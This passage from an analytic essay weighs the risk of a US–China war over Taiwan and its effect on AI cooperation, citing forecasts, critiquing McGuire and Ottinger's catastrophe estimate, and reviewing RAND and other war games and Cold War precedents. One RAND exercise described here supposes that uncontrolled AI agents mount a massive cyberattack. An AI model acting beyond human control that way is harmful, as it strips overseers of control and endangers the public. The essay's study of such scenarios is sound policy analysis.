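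The last figure is a price on the betting site Polymarket, reported in TradingPedia's *Crude Falls as Iran Peace Hopes Grow, Taiwan in Focus* (2026). Traders had staked less than $1 million in that market, compared with almost $54 million on whether the United States would confirm that aliens exist. Such prices can overstate the probability of unlikely events, because someone who bets against an invasion must tie up money for over a year to earn a small profit.

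Xi Jinping reportedly told his army to be ready to take Taiwan by 2027, but US officials now think an invasion before 2028 is increasingly unlikely, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US officials deem Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely before 2028, sources say*. An anti-corruption campaign has delayed the army's preparations, and Beijing wants to see who wins Taiwan's 2028 election. The same officials expect more danger afterwards if the governing party, which stresses Taiwan's separate identity, wins again. *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war* (Liu, 2026) argues that many observers exaggerate the risk of war.

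Expert opinion has been similarly divided for years. Von Sydow (2024), in *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?*, reviewed forecasts from 2013 to 2023. Many experts expected China to use some kind of force within ten years, though not necessarily to invade, but forecasters put the overall risk of war low.

An invasion of Taiwan would become a US–China war only if the United States intervened. *Formosa*, an essay by McGuire and Ottinger on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites public forecasts of a 37% chance of invasion within ten years and a 62% chance that the United States would then intervene, which together give a 23% chance of war by this route. McGuire, who did the essay's analysis, prefers 25% and 50%, which give about 12%. Neither figure includes wars that could start in other ways, such as a blockade, a collision at sea or a crisis in Korea.

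### McGuire's estimate of catastrophe

In the same essay, McGuire and Ottinger estimate that an invasion would add about 1.5 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. Nuclear war accounts for 0.9 points, and AI and biological disasters for the other 0.6.

| Nuclear war | Value | AI and biological catastrophe | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| China invades within ten years | 37% | Risk by 2100 | 10% |
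| The United States intervenes | 50% | Share of the risk that can be reduced | 40% |
| The war turns nuclear | 5% | Share of that which depends on international coordination | 75% |
| | | Share of that which depends on the United States and China | 65% |
| | | Cooperation lost because of the invasion | 33% |
| **Product** | **0.9%** | **Product** | **0.64%** |

The published total of 1.5 points of added risk combines two figures that should not be added together. The nuclear figure includes the 37% chance that China invades, while the AI and biological figure assumes that it already has. Multiplying the AI and biological figure by 37% reduces it to 0.24 points and the total to about 1.2. If both figures instead assume an invasion, the total is about 3.1 points.

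Most of the inputs are also guesses. McGuire and Ottinger say the values in the AI and biological calculation are made up for illustration. The 10% at the top combines a 7% risk from AI with 3% from biology, and the 7% is itself an average of 12% from experts and 2% from people with strong forecasting records. Using only the experts' figures for both dangers raises the result from 0.64 to about 0.9 points, and using only the forecasters' lowers it to about 0.4.

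The 5% chance of nuclear war is McGuire's own judgement. The essay compares it with a 6.7% estimate for crises like the Cuban Missile Crisis and a forecast of about 1% for a war between India and Pakistan. Replacing the 5% with those values, and leaving the other inputs unchanged, would give 1.2 and 0.2 points respectively.

The 33% loss of cooperation comes from assuming that the United States and China would stop coordinating for 25 of the next 75 years. This assumption has better support than it seems to, because the two countries took 26 years after the Korean armistice of 1953 to establish full diplomatic relations.

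Commenters on the essay objected that it leaves out the chip supply, which some thought mattered more than everything else in it. They were unsure which way it would change the result. One reasoned that losing the Taiwanese plants might delay advanced AI by a couple of years and leave more time for safety research, but might also give China a larger share of the world's best chips and make the race closer. McGuire and Ottinger mention the chip supply only in a footnote. They also count only lost cooperation and leave out the wartime pressure to build stronger AI that Barnett expects.

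McGuire estimates the work took about 40 hours and claims no expertise beyond a hobby and a good forecasting record. The essay is useful because it shows every step, so readers can replace the numbers they doubt. But the AI part of its answer, about half a percentage point, is smaller than the uncertainty in almost any of its inputs.

### What war games have tested

Games can show how people reason in a crisis, though they cannot give probabilities. The research organisation RAND runs two-hour exercises in which 10 to 16 people act as the US president's senior security advisers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise that begins with a massive cyberattack from an unknown source. The players later learn that AI agents outside anyone's control are responsible.

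Before they knew this, players wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a runaway AI, so blaming the wrong culprit would have led to the wrong response. This supports the case for an incident channel. But a Chinese message that the attack was an accident would help only if American officials could check it, and many players thought the government lacked the skills to analyse an AI attack quickly.

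*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of another exercise in the series. Players hear that China is spending $200 billion to reach AGI within a year, and then that an American company claims to have reached it. Players who worried most about AI safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China, while those who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American work or obstruct China's. A war would presumably move people from the first group to the second, though the exercise did not test this.

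*AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024* (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, 2024), from Stanford's Hoover Institution, is set in a Taiwan crisis. Players from government, the military, industry and universities had to decide how to use a new AI tool as tension rose between the United States and China. The game did not cover keeping an agreement to limit AI.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes its method as "informed speculation" and concludes that the race to AGI could raise the risk of war in several ways. Its advice includes opening channels with China on AI and running an exercise on when the United States might step in to stop China from developing AGI.

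None of these exercises starts with a working AI agreement and then puts its members at war. In RAND's, nobody plays the Chinese government, so players cannot learn whether China would accept an offer of restraint. In a simple, inexpensive version, two teams could start with a compute cap and an incident channel, fight a limited war over Taiwan, and decide each week which obligations to keep.

### Could a crisis lead to stronger agreements?

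A war or a near miss might instead frighten governments into cooperating. One comment on McGuire and Ottinger's essay raises the possibility that an invasion of Taiwan would make an AI deal more likely. The best precedent is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. Within ten months they had set up a hotline and agreed to test nuclear weapons only underground.

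The crisis seems to have helped. Both leaders had seen how easily events could escape their control and wanted to show that they could work together. But the agreements were modest. France and China refused to join the test ban, and the Soviet arsenal kept growing for more than twenty years.

The United States and the Soviet Union also avoided a war in 1962, which makes the Cuban missile crisis a better precedent for a near miss than for open fighting. The aftermath of the Second World War is less encouraging. In 1946, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what nuclear weapons could do, the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because it would have let in inspectors and removed the Soviet veto over punishments. The two countries had been allies a year earlier, so American and Chinese negotiators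 would start from a worse position after a war over Taiwan.

For a scare to lead to limits on AI, leaders would also have to see that AI was the danger, as they saw that nuclear weapons were in the Cuban missile crisis. If an AI system misread a radar signal and nearly caused a missile exchange, and both sides could establish this, leaders might well accept new limits on AI in command systems. A fight that began with a blockade would more likely convince them that they needed better weapons, including better AI.

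American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the test ban treaty in less than two weeks in July 1963, but they had been discussing a ban since 1958 and already knew where they disagreed. Barnett recommends that the United States and China start similarly, by exchanging information about where their major data centres are and what their AI can do. By December 2026 the two countries had agreed to create an incident channel, but they had not published a draft treaty that a frightened president could take up.
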